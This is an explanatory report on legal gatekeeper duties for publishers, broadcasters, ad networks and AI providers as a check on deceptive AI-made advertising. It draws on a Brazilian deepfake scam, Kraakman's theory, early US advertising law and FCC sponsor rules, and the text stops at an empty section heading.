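# Gatekeeper duties on publishers, broadcasters, ad networks and AI providers as a check on deceptive AI persuasion

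## What is a gatekeeper duty, and when should one work?

A gatekeeper duty is a legal obligation on an intermediary to label, check, refuse, record or remove what its customers send through it. An intermediary is a business that carries, hosts, sells space for or supplies the tools for someone else's message, such as a newspaper, broadcaster, phone carrier, advertising platform or AI provider. Legislators have used such duties since at least 1912, when the US Congress required newspapers to mark paid articles as advertisements. Interest has revived because generative AI lets almost anyone produce a convincing face, voice or letter very cheaply. The people who use it to deceive are often anonymous or abroad, but regulators can usually find and fine the businesses that carry their messages.

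### The businesses behind one fake endorsement

In 2025 Brazilian police broke up a group that had bought Instagram ads in which an AI-made copy of the model Gisele Bündchen offered a nonexistent "free anti-wrinkle set" to anyone who paid the shipping. Knobloch reports in *Brazil*, for the German technology site Heise, that the investigation began with one victim, who had lost 44.57 reais (about 7 euros). Police arrested four suspects and froze assets in five states, and investigators found more than 20 million reais ($3.9 million) in suspicious funds, according to Reuters' *Brazilian scammers, raking in millions, used Gisele Bundchen deepfakes on Instagram ads* (2025).

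The chain starts with a model provider, the developer of the AI system that generated the video and the voice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the scam from August 2024 to October 2025 but does not name the developers of the deepfake and synthetic-audio technology. It is therefore unclear whether the group used an API provider or an open-weight model. An API provider lets outside software use its model over the internet and can cut off a customer, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement.

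The group was the advertiser. It wrote the message, so it was not an intermediary. Instagram's owner, Meta, was the ad network, a company that sells and places advertising, often by automated auction. Meta was also the host, because the ads ran on its own service. A scheme like this also needs a web host for the site that takes orders, and a bank or payment firm to move the money. The viewer, at the end of the chain, sees a famous face and a small shipping fee.

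### Kraakman's theory

Most thinking about when to put duties on such businesses starts from *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the Harvard law professor Reinier Kraakman. It defined gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper has something the wrongdoer needs, but is neither the main author of the wrong nor its main beneficiary. Kraakman was writing about financial and white-collar wrongdoing, where the gatekeepers are lawyers and accountants. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied the framework to the internet.

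Kraakman set four conditions for a gatekeeper duty to work. The misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers can deter it. The gatekeeper's private incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers it could use. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, such as the inconvenience of checks for honest customers.

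The Brazilian ads easily meet the first condition. Most victims lost less than 100 reais and did not report it, which a police spokeswoman called a kind of "statistical immunity" for the fraudsters. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, so even a harsh sentence deters little when the chance is close to zero. A fine deters even less when the fraudster has no assets that a court can reach.

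It is more contested whether private incentives are too weak. An ad network earns money from deceptive ads as well as honest ones. The oncologist Drauzio Varella, whom Brazilian advertisers had impersonated to sell health products, called Meta's platforms "partners in the fraud" that earn billions by spreading it, according to Arab News' *Meta sues Brazil, China advertisers over celebrity deepfake scams*. But Meta also has reasons to act, because users who lose money stop trusting ads, and brands complain when fraudsters copy them. Meta (2026) announced lawsuits against advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, and described a programme that protects the images of more than 500,000 public figures. These steps are good evidence that Meta has an incentive to act, but weak evidence that the incentive is large enough, because Meta did not publish how many deceptive ads got through.

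### How wrongdoers get past the gate

Kraakman's third condition is the hardest to meet. Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a later survey of the field, that when the misconduct is intentional, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. An advertiser whom one network refuses can try another. Such displacement, the movement of harmful activity to another country, service or channel when one is closed to it, can also waste money. If one network tightens its checks and the fraudsters move to a rival, the rival has to tighten too, and both may spend more than the reduction in fraud is worth.

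Some wrongdoers don't need the gatekeeper at all. Zittrain observed that newer peer-to-peer file-sharing programs needed no central website that a court could shut down, and predicted that pressure would shift to the people who wrote the software. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, because once the parameters are public, the developer has no further service to withhold.

Wrongdoers can also corrupt the gatekeeper. Accountants and lawyers depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to police, and those clients can leave. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, gives the example of Facebook, which a US regulator had ordered to hire an outside auditor of its privacy practices. If the auditor refused to sign off, Facebook could hire another. Van Loo argues that large firms at the centre of a market are stronger enforcers, because each business they police needs them more than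 they need it. By that reasoning, Meta should be a tougher gatekeeper than a small publisher with a handful of advertisers.

A large network can still have corrupt business partners, though. In 2026 Meta sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners. They had offered fake account-restoration services and rented out access to trusted accounts, which helped clients evade Meta's enforcement.

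An honest gatekeeper can be fooled. Meta sued an advertiser in Vietnam for cloaking, in which the website behind an ad shows one page to the review system and another to real users. The advertiser offered cut-price branded goods, took card details and then charged unauthorised recurring fees.

### What a duty can demand

Kraakman distinguished three roles for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who fail some simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. The table divides duties on message carriers more finely, into seven types, and shows what each would mean for the Bündchen ad.

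| Duty | What the intermediary must do | In the Bündchen ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Attach a notice about who paid or how someone made the material | Meta names the payer, or marks the video as AI-made |
| Ask | Put a question to the customer and pass on or file the answer | Meta asks whether the ad shows a real person's likeness |
| Verify | Check the answer against evidence | Meta checks the buyer's identity papers, or Bündchen's consent |
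| Refuse | Turn away a stated kind of customer or content | The model provider declines to clone her voice, or Meta rejects the ad |
| Keep records | Store who bought what, and publish it or hand it over | Meta's files lead police to the buyer |
| Remove on notice | Take material down after a complaint | Meta deletes the ad when Bündchen reports it |
| Compensate | Repay people whom the message cheated | Meta or a bank refunds the 44.57 reais |

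Asking is inexpensive, but fraudsters can lie, so asking alone mostly affects people who are honest or careless. Verifying the answers addresses this but costs more. Examples include the know-your-customer checks that banks perform and advertiser verification, which checks an advertiser's identity, and sometimes its licence, before its ads may run. Removal on notice happens after some of the harm is done and depends on someone complaining, which few of the Brazilian victims did. Keeping records doesn't prevent the initial harm, but it makes catching the author later more likely. Compensation, unlike the other duties, lets the intermediary decide how to screen and makes it pay when screening fails.

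### When a failure costs money

Each duty needs a rule for when an intermediary is liable. Under strict liability, it pays whenever a deceptive ad runs, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. US broadcasting law has a standard of this type, which requires stations to use reasonable diligence to learn who is behind sponsored material. Under a knowledge test, which is narrower still, an intermediary pays only if it knew or had reason to know of the deception. Conditional immunity protects it as long as it meets stated terms, and blanket immunity protects it regardless. Brazil's Supreme Court adopted a conditional rule in June 2025. Platforms can be liable for criminal ads if they fail to act swiftly, The Sun (Malaysia) reported, even without a prior court order.

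A badly chosen liability test can penalize an intermediary for checking the content it carries. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookseller, and cleared it because it had no reason to know what was in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court held a competitor, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its message boards. Congress overrode that ruling in 1996.

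Kraakman's survey describes the problem in general terms, crediting the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen. Monitoring helps a firm prevent misconduct, but it also raises the chance that the firm will be held liable for whatever it fails to prevent, so a strictly liable firm may monitor too little. A negligence rule removes this disincentive because a careful firm is not liable for the misconduct it misses, but that also leaves the firm with no reason to shrink a risky line of business. Arlen and Kraakman therefore explored composite rules, which penalise a failure to monitor and add some strict liability. They concede that such rules cost more to administer. For an ad network, a composite rule might mean a fine for skipping identity checks plus a duty to refund part of what victims lose.

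### The incentive to screen

Whatever the test, a profit-seeking intermediary will compare two sums. Let p be the probability that a regulator detects its failure to screen, F the fine, R the revenue it loses by turning customers away and C the cost of screening. It screens when

p × F > R + C

Checking pays for a gatekeeper only if the expected penalty it avoids exceeds the lost revenue plus the cost of the checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scam campaign would bring a network $10,000 and a proper check costs $500. With a fine of $200,000, checking pays only if the regulator catches more than 5.25% of failures. If the regulator catches 1%, the expected penalty is $2,000 and the network does better by skipping the check. The fine would then have to exceed $1.05 million to make checking worthwhile. Lawsuits and lost reputation strengthen the incentive to check. Imperfect screening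 weakens it under strict liability, since a filter that misses a tenth of the fraud leaves roughly a tenth of the penalty in place.

The condition treats screening as a single decision, but a platform decides about each ad separately. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) describes a platform that can initially observe only the probability that an item is harmful. The platform can take the item down, leave it up, or pay to find out whether it is harmful.

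Suppose, again with invented prices and a strict rule, that the platform earns $10 from an ad, expects to pay $50 if it leaves up one that proves deceptive, and can investigate for $2. Its most profitable policy is to leave up ads with less than a 5% chance of being deceptive, investigate those between 5% and 80%, and remove the rest without investigating. If the expected penalty falls below $10, it leaves everything up, including ads it knows to be fraudulent.

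If the penalty stays at $50 but the ad is worth only $1, investigating is never worth the cost. The platform removes any ad with more than a 2% chance of being deceptive, including ads that are 97% likely to be honest. This is over-blocking, in which an intermediary refuses or removes lawful material to avoid liability. In this example it falls on the smallest customers, because their ads earn the platform less than a check would cost.

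### Why a good filter blocks mostly honest ads

Even a gatekeeper with every incentive to screen can end up flagging more honest ads than deceptive ones. If 1% of one million ads (10,000) are deceptive, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ads will flag 9,000 deceptive ads and 49,500 honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
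| Allowed | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the ads the filter blocks are deceptive. Viewers still benefit greatly, because the deceptive share of the ads that run falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But honest advertisers have ads blocked, and the network loses revenue. If all ads earn the same, about 85% of that lost revenue would have come from honest advertisers.

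The cause is that honest ads outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. If d is the deceptive share of all ads, s the share of deceptive ads that the filter catches and f the share of honest ads that it wrongly flags, then the deceptive share of blocked ads is

s × d / (s × d + f × (1 − d))

A filter that caught every deceptive ad would raise the share of blocked ads that are deceptive only to 17%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. Using the same filter only on a riskier group of ads would have a similar effect. If 10% of health ads with a celebrity's face are deceptive, two-thirds of those the filter blocks will be deceptive. This is a strong argument for narrow duties.

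Human review of flagged ads also helps. At $2 an ad, checking the 58,500 blocked ads costs $117,000, or $13 for each deceptive ad confirmed. Reviewing all one million ads would cost $200 for each deceptive ad confirmed. If the reviewers make no mistakes, all 49,500 honest ads among those blocked can run. Cloaking undermines this step too, because a reviewer who lands on the clean page will approve the ad.

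### Who speaks, who pays and what is true

Deceptive AI-generated persuasion is content made with generative AI that tries to change beliefs or choices while misleading people about the speaker, the payer or the facts. Deception about the speaker makes people think a message comes from someone other than its real source, as when software clones a voice or writes one lobbyist's letters in the names of a hundred invented citizens. Deception about the payer hides who paid for a message, or that anyone paid for it. Deception about the facts means making false claims, whoever delivers them. The Bündchen ad involved all three, since she never said the words, the buyers used her face to hide their identity, and the anti-wrinkle set did not exist.

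These kinds of deception often occur separately. A real influencer may praise a good product without disclosing the fee. A campaign may attribute accurate claims to a doctor who does not exist. A company may advertise under its own name but use an AI-made picture of results that no customer has had.

Intermediaries differ in how well they can detect deception about who paid for a message, who is speaking in it, and whether its claims are true. An ad network takes the money, so it has some information about the payer, although the payer may hide behind a shell company or a rented account. A model provider may see the request to clone a particular voice but know nothing about who will fund the ad. Matching faces against a list of celebrities can expose a fake Bündchen but not an invented doctor, who has no original to match. Whether a claim is true is the hardest to check, because that usually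 takes evidence from outside the message. Zittrain made this point about early bulletin boards, whose operators would have had to judge the truth of everything that crossed their systems. A label stating that AI made a video does not settle any of the three questions, since honest advertisers also use AI and a fraudster can hire a lookalike instead.

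## What have publishers had to check before printing an advertisement?

Around 1900, American law placed almost no duties on newspapers that printed advertisements, and some of the heaviest advertisers sold patent medicines that did not work. These were branded remedies, sold without a prescription and usually made to a secret formula. Some were mostly cheap alcohol, and others contained opium or cocaine. In *The Great American Fraud*, a series for Collier's magazine, Adams (1905) expected Americans to spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year. Adams argued that the trade would end within five years if newspapers, magazines and medical journals refused the ads.

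### Why newspapers defended their advertisers

Newspapers had strong reasons to keep taking the ads. In a companion article reprinted in the same book, Mark Sullivan estimated that Americans paid $100 million a year for patent medicines at retail prices and that $40 million of it went to newspapers. That is a campaigner's estimate, but Frank Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure and led the manufacturers' trade association, had put the larger firms' spending at $20 million some six years earlier. Even that came to more than $1,000 for every periodical in the country.

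Manufacturers used their advertising contracts to gain newspapers' political support. Cheney printed a clause in red type across each contract that cancelled it if a state or Congress passed a law restricting the sale of such medicines. He told the association that 15,000 to 16,000 newspapers had signed. When Illinois politicians tried to charge him $300, he reminded about forty papers of the clause, and by his account all of them ran an article the next week.

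Other makers, including the J. C. Ayer Company, added a clause that let them cancel if the paper printed anything harmful to their interests. In March 1905 the lower house of the Massachusetts legislature spent an afternoon debating a bill to make manufacturers list the contents on the bottle, and members passed round some Peruna, a best-selling tonic, to taste. The Springfield Republican was the only daily newspaper in the state to report the debate.

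Cheney denied that he meant to control the press. He wrote to a Kansas editor that he signed three-year contracts and did not want to pay for ads in a state where he could no longer sell. The risk was real, since North Dakota had just passed a disclosure law and the manufacturers had pulled out. But Cheney had also told his colleagues that the point was "to shift the responsibility" to the newspapers. In February 1905 he wrote to Massachusetts papers, listing five bills by number and referring the papers to their contracts. The clause was probably meant both to protect him from losses and to threaten the newspapers.

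Some publications did refuse the ads. The Ladies' Home Journal had turned them away since 1892, and its editor, Edward Bok, published attacks on the trade. The Emporia Gazette in Kansas gave them up too. The Pittsburg Gazette tried, got no support from the public and went back to taking them. Most papers, though, had a financial incentive to run the deceptive ads, and a paper that gave up the money could not stop its readers from seeing them in a rival.

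### The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912

Advertisers also bought space that did not look like advertising. Adams reported that during a yellow-fever outbreak in New Orleans, several southern newspapers presented an "interview" with the president of Peruna's maker as news. One medical journal rejected an article promoting a new drug, even when the sender offered to pay advertising rates. More than twenty other medical publications then ran it as ordinary reading matter.

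Six years after regulating the labels on medicine bottles, Congress placed duties on publishers through the Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912, a provision of that year's Post Office budget law. The Act required newspapers and magazines to file and print the names of their editors, owners and main creditors twice a year, and to mark as "advertisement" any editorial or other reading matter they were paid to print. An editor or publisher who left off the label faced a fine of $50 to $500, but the Act placed no duty on the advertiser.

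Two New York publishers sued, arguing that Congress was regulating journalism under cover of regulating the mail. They said that the Post Office had protested against the law and that the labelling rule did not mention the mail. In Lewis Publishing v. Morgan (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court read the law narrowly and ruled against them. A publisher "entered" a newspaper at a post office to get second-class postage, the cheap rate for periodicals, and the Court treated both parts of the law as conditions of that rate. Labelling carried a separate fine only because it concerned what a publisher did after entry, so it could not be a condition of entry.

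The government estimated that letter postage was eighty times the newspaper rate and that second-class mail lost $70 million a year. Since 1879 Congress had refused the low rate to publications designed mainly for advertising. The Court reasoned that if Congress could ask whether a whole publication was mainly advertising, it could also ask which articles were paid for. But the justices declined to endorse the government's broader claim of unlimited power to decide what the mail carries.

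Lewis is therefore good authority for a labelling duty attached to a public subsidy, but weaker authority for one imposed on a business that receives nothing in return. Congress made a similar bargain with radio stations in 1927, when it modelled their sponsorship rule on the 1912 Act (Kielbowicz and Lawson, 2004, *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*).

The evidence on compliance is anecdotal. A Utah newspaper, in a notice headed *Advertising*, promised to label any ad that did not look like one, but called the rule "bunk" that no honest publication needed. Publications that broke the rule had little to fear, because often only the publisher and the advertiser knew about a payment, and the maximum fine of $500 was small compared with the advertising accounts of the period. One New York quack had paid a single newspaper $20,000 within a year. The law's wording also did not clearly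 cover editorials like those Cheney prompted. Newspapers wrote them to protect contracts for ordinary ads, so a prosecutor would have had to show that the contract was also payment for the editorial.

### Who answers for a false ad?

Labeling an ad as paid does not stop it from making false claims. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has made it illegal to disseminate a false advertisement for food, drugs, medical devices or cosmetics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the act. Section 14 makes some violations a crime, but exempts a publisher or broadcaster that gives the FTC the advertiser's name and address on request. Publishers therefore need to keep a record of the advertiser's details, but the section does not require them to check whether the claims are true.

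Galloway, Rotfeld and Richards (2005), in *Holding Media Responsible for Deceptive Weight-Loss Advertising*, note that this exemption covers only the criminal penalty. They argue that Congress would not have needed to write the exemption if publishers were already outside the Act, so the FTC could still order a newspaper to stop running false ads. That is a fair reading of the text, but the agency has seldom tested it. Its weight-loss complaints from 1951 to 2009 most often named advertisers and their executives.

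The best-known American case about an unchecked ad involved a full-page appeal for funds that supporters of Martin Luther King placed in the New York Times in 1960. The ad got some details of events in Montgomery, Alabama, wrong, and L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel and won $500,000 in the Alabama courts. Nobody at the Times had compared the ad with the paper's own news reports. The advertising department had relied on the well-known names listed in it, but four of the ministers listed testified that they had never agreed to appear.

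In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the libel award against the Times. It held that a public official could recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Times's failure to check the advertisement against its own files was at most negligence, which did not meet that standard.

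Galloway and colleagues argue that people read too much into this ruling, which protected a political message against a libel suit by an official. In Gertz v. Welch (1974) the Court allowed states to hold publishers liable for defaming private individuals if the publisher was at fault in some way, and it has long held that misleading commercial ads have no constitutional protection. On this view the government may punish a publisher that carries deceptive ads, provided it does not impose strict liability. They concede that publishers would then have to decide which ads are false, which is the main difficulty.

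### Two murders and one magazine

In two lawsuits against Soldier of Fortune, a magazine for mercenaries and gun enthusiasts, American courts considered what a publisher should notice in an advertisement. Both suits followed murders by men who had advertised in the magazine's classified columns.

In 1984, John Wayne Hearn ran an ad in *Soldier of Fortune* seeking work for former Marines and Vietnam veterans, including "high risk assignments". He testified that he meant to recruit bodyguards and security staff, but about 90% of the people who replied wanted something illegal. One of them, Robert Black, hired him to kill Black's wife, Sandra. A jury awarded her son and mother $9.4 million in a negligence suit against the magazine, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc* (1989).

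That appeals court reversed the verdict after weighing the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it, the usual test in American negligence law. The risk was grave, and the plaintiffs had tied between seven and nine of the magazine's ads to crimes or criminal plots. But the staff denied knowing this, and Hearn's wording was ambiguous. The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz had studied the magazine's ads and given up trying to separate the lawful from the unlawful. The court reasoned that to catch Hearn, a publisher would have to turn away or investigate a great many innocent advertisers. The Los Angeles Times' *Mercenary Murder Award Upset* (1989) reported that the judges applied Texas liability law and left the First Amendment aside.

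In 1985, *Soldier of Fortune* magazine ran an ad for Michael Savage that began "GUN FOR HIRE". It called him a professional mercenary, promised privacy and said he would consider all jobs. He later took part in a murder for hire, and the victim's sons sued the magazine. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1990), the trial judge found that the publisher could recognise an offer of crime as readily as the readers obviously had.

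In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment for the family under Georgia law. The court agreed that a magazine has no duty to investigate every ad. A publisher is liable only if the ad "on its face" would alert a reasonably prudent person to a clearly identifiable and unreasonable risk to the public. Police had contacted Soldier of Fortune about crimes linked to earlier ads.

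The two courts used much the same balancing test, and the outcomes differed mostly because the publisher would have had to investigate Hearn to discover the danger but only had to read Savage's ad. The difference was not quite that clear, because Savage also listed bodyguard and courier work, and Dietz's failure to sort the ads suggests that "gun for hire" might be ambiguous too. Still, Braun sets a workable standard for ads whose wording shows the danger. It would do little against a competent fraud. Gisele Bündchen's face above an offer of free anti-wrinkle cream gives readers no reason for alarm unless they already know that the video is fake.

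### The FTC's list of impossible claims

Some false claims are easier to spot than others, and the FTC built a campaign on them. It brought more than 100 cases over weight-loss advertising in the decade to 2005, but the ads continued to appear. At a workshop in November 2002, it asked ten scientists which common weight-loss claims could not be true, then asked media companies why they printed those claims.

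The media panel was unenthusiastic. Michael Pashby of the Magazine Publishers of America said that magazine staff commonly check ads for things like nudity and placement without reading them. He warned that publishers forced to judge weight-loss claims would reject all weight-loss ads. Another speaker pointed out that Good Housekeeping's unusually thorough screening cost about $2.4 million a year. Frederick Schauer, a Harvard professor, replied that uncertainty causes this kind of blanket rejection, so concrete instructions would reduce it.

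The FTC followed Schauer's logic. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, began asking the media to "do the right thing" in February 2003, and that December the agency sent out *Bogus Weight Loss Claims* (2003), a booklet listing seven "red flag" claims. One was that users could lose two pounds a week for a month or more without eating less or exercising more. Another was that a product worn on the body or rubbed into the skin could cause substantial weight loss. An advertising clerk could check an ad against the list without knowing any science. Participation was voluntary, though one commissioner had hinted that the media might face liability if they did nothing.

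The FTC's *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) compared ads from February to May 2001 with ads from the same months of 2004 to see whether the campaign had worked. For 2001, staff started with an earlier collection of 300 ads and kept the 98 that promoted the relevant products, such as supplements, creams and patches, in print or on television or radio. For 2004, a contractor gathered 1,156 ads, and 293 remained after duplicates and ads for other products were removed.

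| Ads containing a red-flag claim | 2001 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comparable ads | 48 of 98 (49%) | 45 of 293 (15%) |
| Ads promising two pounds a week without dieting or exercise | 42 of 98 (43%) | 16 of 293 (5%) |
| Different ads in selected national magazines | 6 of 13 (46%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Total appearances of those magazine ads | 11 of 30 (37%) | 7 of 49 (14%) |

The fall is large, but the FTC said it could not attribute the fall to the campaign. The survey had no comparison group of media the agency had not contacted, and no readings between 2001 and 2004 to show when the fall began. The same advertisers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity. A federal ban on supplements containing the stimulant ephedra took effect in April 2004, which may have removed some boldly advertised products.

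Differences in method also affect the comparison. FTC staff and a partner coalition collected the 2001 ads without drawing a random sample, whereas the contractor in 2004 monitored a fixed list of stations and publications. FTC staff then reviewed every ad the contractor had flagged and overruled it on 19 of them. They did not check the unflagged ads in the same way, so their review would lower the count. But this cannot explain most of the drop, because even if all 19 had counted, the 2004 share would have been about 22%, less than half the 2001 figure.

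The number of different magazine ads with a red-flag claim barely changed, from six to five, while the number without one rose from seven to 29. Magazines may have made advertisers tone down their copy, or the additional ads may have come from new advertisers who never made such claims.

The survey did not measure whether advertisers had rephrased banned claims or moved them to the internet, so the main doubt is whether the ads became more honest or only better worded. In 2004, 47% of the ads still used testimonials, and in 55 ads an endorser claimed to have lost at least 40 pounds. Schein, Avery and Eisenberg (2021), in *Missing the Mark*, examined ads in national magazines and on television from 2010 and 2011. They concluded that the campaign had failed to stop deceptive claims and that manufacturers had found other ways to convey them. The ads might have been worse without the list, but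 this finding suggests that advertisers adapt to a fixed list within a few years. The FTC reissued its guide in January 2014 under the title Gut Check, with the same seven types of claim, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Updates Its Media Guide on Weight Loss Claims*.

### What US publishers owe today

An American newspaper or magazine in 2026 still has no general duty to find out whether an ad is true. It takes a legal risk if it prints an ad that it knows is false or, in a state whose courts follow Braun, one that is dangerous on its face. Its firmer duties are about disclosing payment and identifying advertisers. The 1912 labelling rule is still in the federal criminal code, and a publisher that wants the Section 14 exemption must be able to tell the FTC who bought the ad.

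Neither duty requires the publisher to check that the buyer's name is real. The labelling rule also applies only to publications sent by mail, so it does not cover online-only publications. A separate federal law gives online services broad immunity for what other people post.

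## Did sponsor announcements tell audiences who was persuading them?

American stations have had to name their sponsors on the air since 1927. This duty, known as sponsorship identification, went further than the 1912 newspaper rule, which did not require newspapers to say who had paid.

Section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927 required stations to announce, during the broadcast, who had paid for or furnished any material for which they directly or indirectly received "service, money, or any other valuable consideration". Representative Emanuel Celler proposed an amendment requiring stations to call such material "advertising" as well, but it did not pass. In 1934 Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license and regulate stations, and carried the rule almost unchanged into section 317 of the new Communications Act.

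Kielbowicz and Lawson show that for years regulators had little need for section 317, which required broadcasters to announce sponsors. Advertisers in the 1930s paid for whole programmes and wanted the credit, so they put their names in the titles and sometimes worked their products into the scripts. The FCC's annual report for 1940 recorded three complaints under the section.

### Sponsors who preferred to stay hidden

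Groups promoting ideas or candidates had more to gain from hiding their role. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a business lobby, supplied the series *Businessmen Look to the Future*, which some stations aired without saying where it came from. Listeners to other programmes heard only that a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League" had provided the material. During the 1944 election campaign both parties distributed recorded spots, and some local stations introduced them only as "political announcements".

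The FCC's first detailed rules, issued in December 1944, were strictest for programmes about politics or public affairs. If a station received anything of value for airing one, including free scripts, recordings, performers or production help, it had to announce this at the beginning and the end, or once if the programme lasted less than five minutes. It had to name any company or committee that supplied the programme and keep a list of that group's leaders in a public file. If the station knew that a buyer was acting for someone else, it had to name that person.

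Commercial programmes could identify their sponsor by the company's name, its trade name or just the name of the product. The FCC's draft had required stations to use the words "paid for or furnished" for these programmes too. The broadcasters' trade association and the advertising agencies objected that sponsors already repeated their names throughout a programme. After talks with the broadcasters' lawyers, the FCC dropped the wording and so avoided a round of hearings. The industry welcomed the political rules, which stopped parties from borrowing a station's prestige.

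An Albuquerque station soon asked how hard it had to look for the real source of the money. The FCC replied in 1946 that the station must take "all reasonable measures". For example, if a speaker wanted to buy more time than he seemed able to afford, the station should investigate where the funds came from. The FCC also told stations that they could not avoid this work by refusing all political and issue programmes, an early attempt to prevent over-blocking.

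### The Kohler films

The FCC's only sustained enforcement of its sponsor announcement rules before the payola scandal of 1959 grew out of a strike at the Kohler Company. In 1958 a Senate committee held hearings on the dispute. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) paid a Washington television station to produce hour-long daily summaries of the testimony, as part of a campaign to discredit unions. It offered the film to other stations for $475, and when they declined to pay, it gave the film away. The accompanying script named the Washington station as the source and did not mention NAM. Some stations never dealt with NAM. A Minneapolis station, for example, passed the summaries to one in Fargo, North Dakota, which relayed them to others in the state.

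Between 1958 and 1960 the FCC issued decisions involving at least 28 stations. It held that the rules covered reports of news events and that free film counted as valuable consideration. One station had used only clips, which it compared to library footage, but the FCC replied that the station had run them because they cost nothing. The FCC required "the highest degree of diligence" in finding the source of political and controversial material. It found that stations that dealt directly with NAM had not shown even ordinary prudence, and that stations that got the film from another station should have noticed something odd in it and telephoned the sender.

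The FCC concluded that no station had wilfully broken the rules. It put a note in each station's file to consider when the licence came up for renewal, and it renewed the licences of one owner, Storer Broadcasting, with only such a note added. A licence was worth far more than any fine, so the notes carried some threat. But a manager who saw how the cases ended would have had little reason to make that telephone call next time.

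### The sponsor behind the sponsor

In 1960, after the payola scandal, Congress added the reasonable-diligence standard to section 317, which requires a station to seek information about payments from its employees and from the people it deals with directly. Congress did not say what a station should do when the people it deals with are a front for someone else.

In Kentucky's 1963 election for governor, the television station WHAS sold half an hour for an attack on A. B. Chandler. The advertising agency first listed the sponsor as Business Friends for Breathitt, a group named for Chandler's rival, and within a week changed it to the Committee for Good Government. The contract still included Breathitt's name, but the station left it out of the sponsor announcement. The FCC fined WHAS $1,000. The station refused to pay, and the federal courts sided with it, ruling that it could name either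 the apparent sponsor or the real one. The FCC rewrote the rule in 1975, and a station now has to name the true sponsor if it knows, or could learn through reasonable diligence, that the buyer is acting for someone else.

*The FCC's Abandonment of Sponsorship Identification Regulation* (2016), a note in the Washington University Law Review, describes what became of that change. When California voted on a proposal to restrict smoking in public, tobacco companies provided 98% of the money for Californians Against Regulatory Excess, but stations named only the group as the sponsor. The FCC accepted the group's assurance that the companies did not control its messages. In Loveday v. FCC (1983), a federal appeals court agreed. The judges found no sign that Congress had meant stations to investigate, which smaller stations would struggle to afford. They also feared that campaigns would raise doubts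 about each other's sponsors to keep opposing ads off the air.

In a 1996 case, the FCC said stations could take a buyer's word about who was sponsoring an ad unless someone gave them "credible, unrefuted evidence" that a third party was directing the buyer. The Tobacco Institute had supplied all but $20 of the $2.66 million that an Oregon group raised. The FCC found that the stations running the group's ads should have named the Institute, but it took no action because the evidence had reached them late.

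In 2014 the FCC dismissed a complaint against the Washington station WJLA, which had named the NextGen Climate Action Committee as the sponsor of ads in the race for governor of Virginia. WJLA's own newsroom had reported that the billionaire Tom Steyer, NextGen's founder, was about to put a large sum into that race. The FCC said it might have taken a different approach if the complainants had gone to the station first.

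The law review note concludes, a little too strongly, that the FCC now expects effectively nothing of broadcasters. A watchdog group or rival campaign may still force a change by sending a station proof. But the job of finding the true sponsor has largely passed from the station to its critics, who may not see an ad until it is running.

### What 240 stations knew about their political advertisers

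Television stations have had to post their records of political advertising online since 2012, so researchers can check how much the stations find out about who is behind the ads. *Who's Behind That Political Ad?* (Moran, 2017, International Journal of Communication) examined filings for ads that groups other than candidates bought in 2016. The sample covered 240 stations in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Wisconsin and Florida, four of that year's most contested states.

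Of 1,220 filings, 788 (65%) contained a complete sponsor form. Of the other 432, 280 did not fully identify the people in charge of the sponsoring group, and 65 wrongly stated that the ad did not concern a matter of national importance. Eleven forms were blank.

Only 10 of the 240 stations showed clear evidence that they had looked into their sponsors properly. One was WLWT in Cincinnati, which sought extra names from the board of AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. Another Cincinnati station filed the same AARP ad as having nothing to do with national issues. WLWT also asked a committee called Fighting for Ohio for more names. The committee refused, but the station had met its legal duty by asking.

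Moran studied paperwork, not broadcasts, so an ad with a blank form may still have carried a correct announcement. Some stations may also have checked a sponsor without recording it in the file, so ten is a minimum. But better forms would not make a sponsor's name more informative. Michael Bloomberg provided all the money that Independence USA PAC received, more than $27 million. Stations that announced the committee's name copied it accurately, but the name did not tell viewers that the money came from him.

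### Advertising inside the programme

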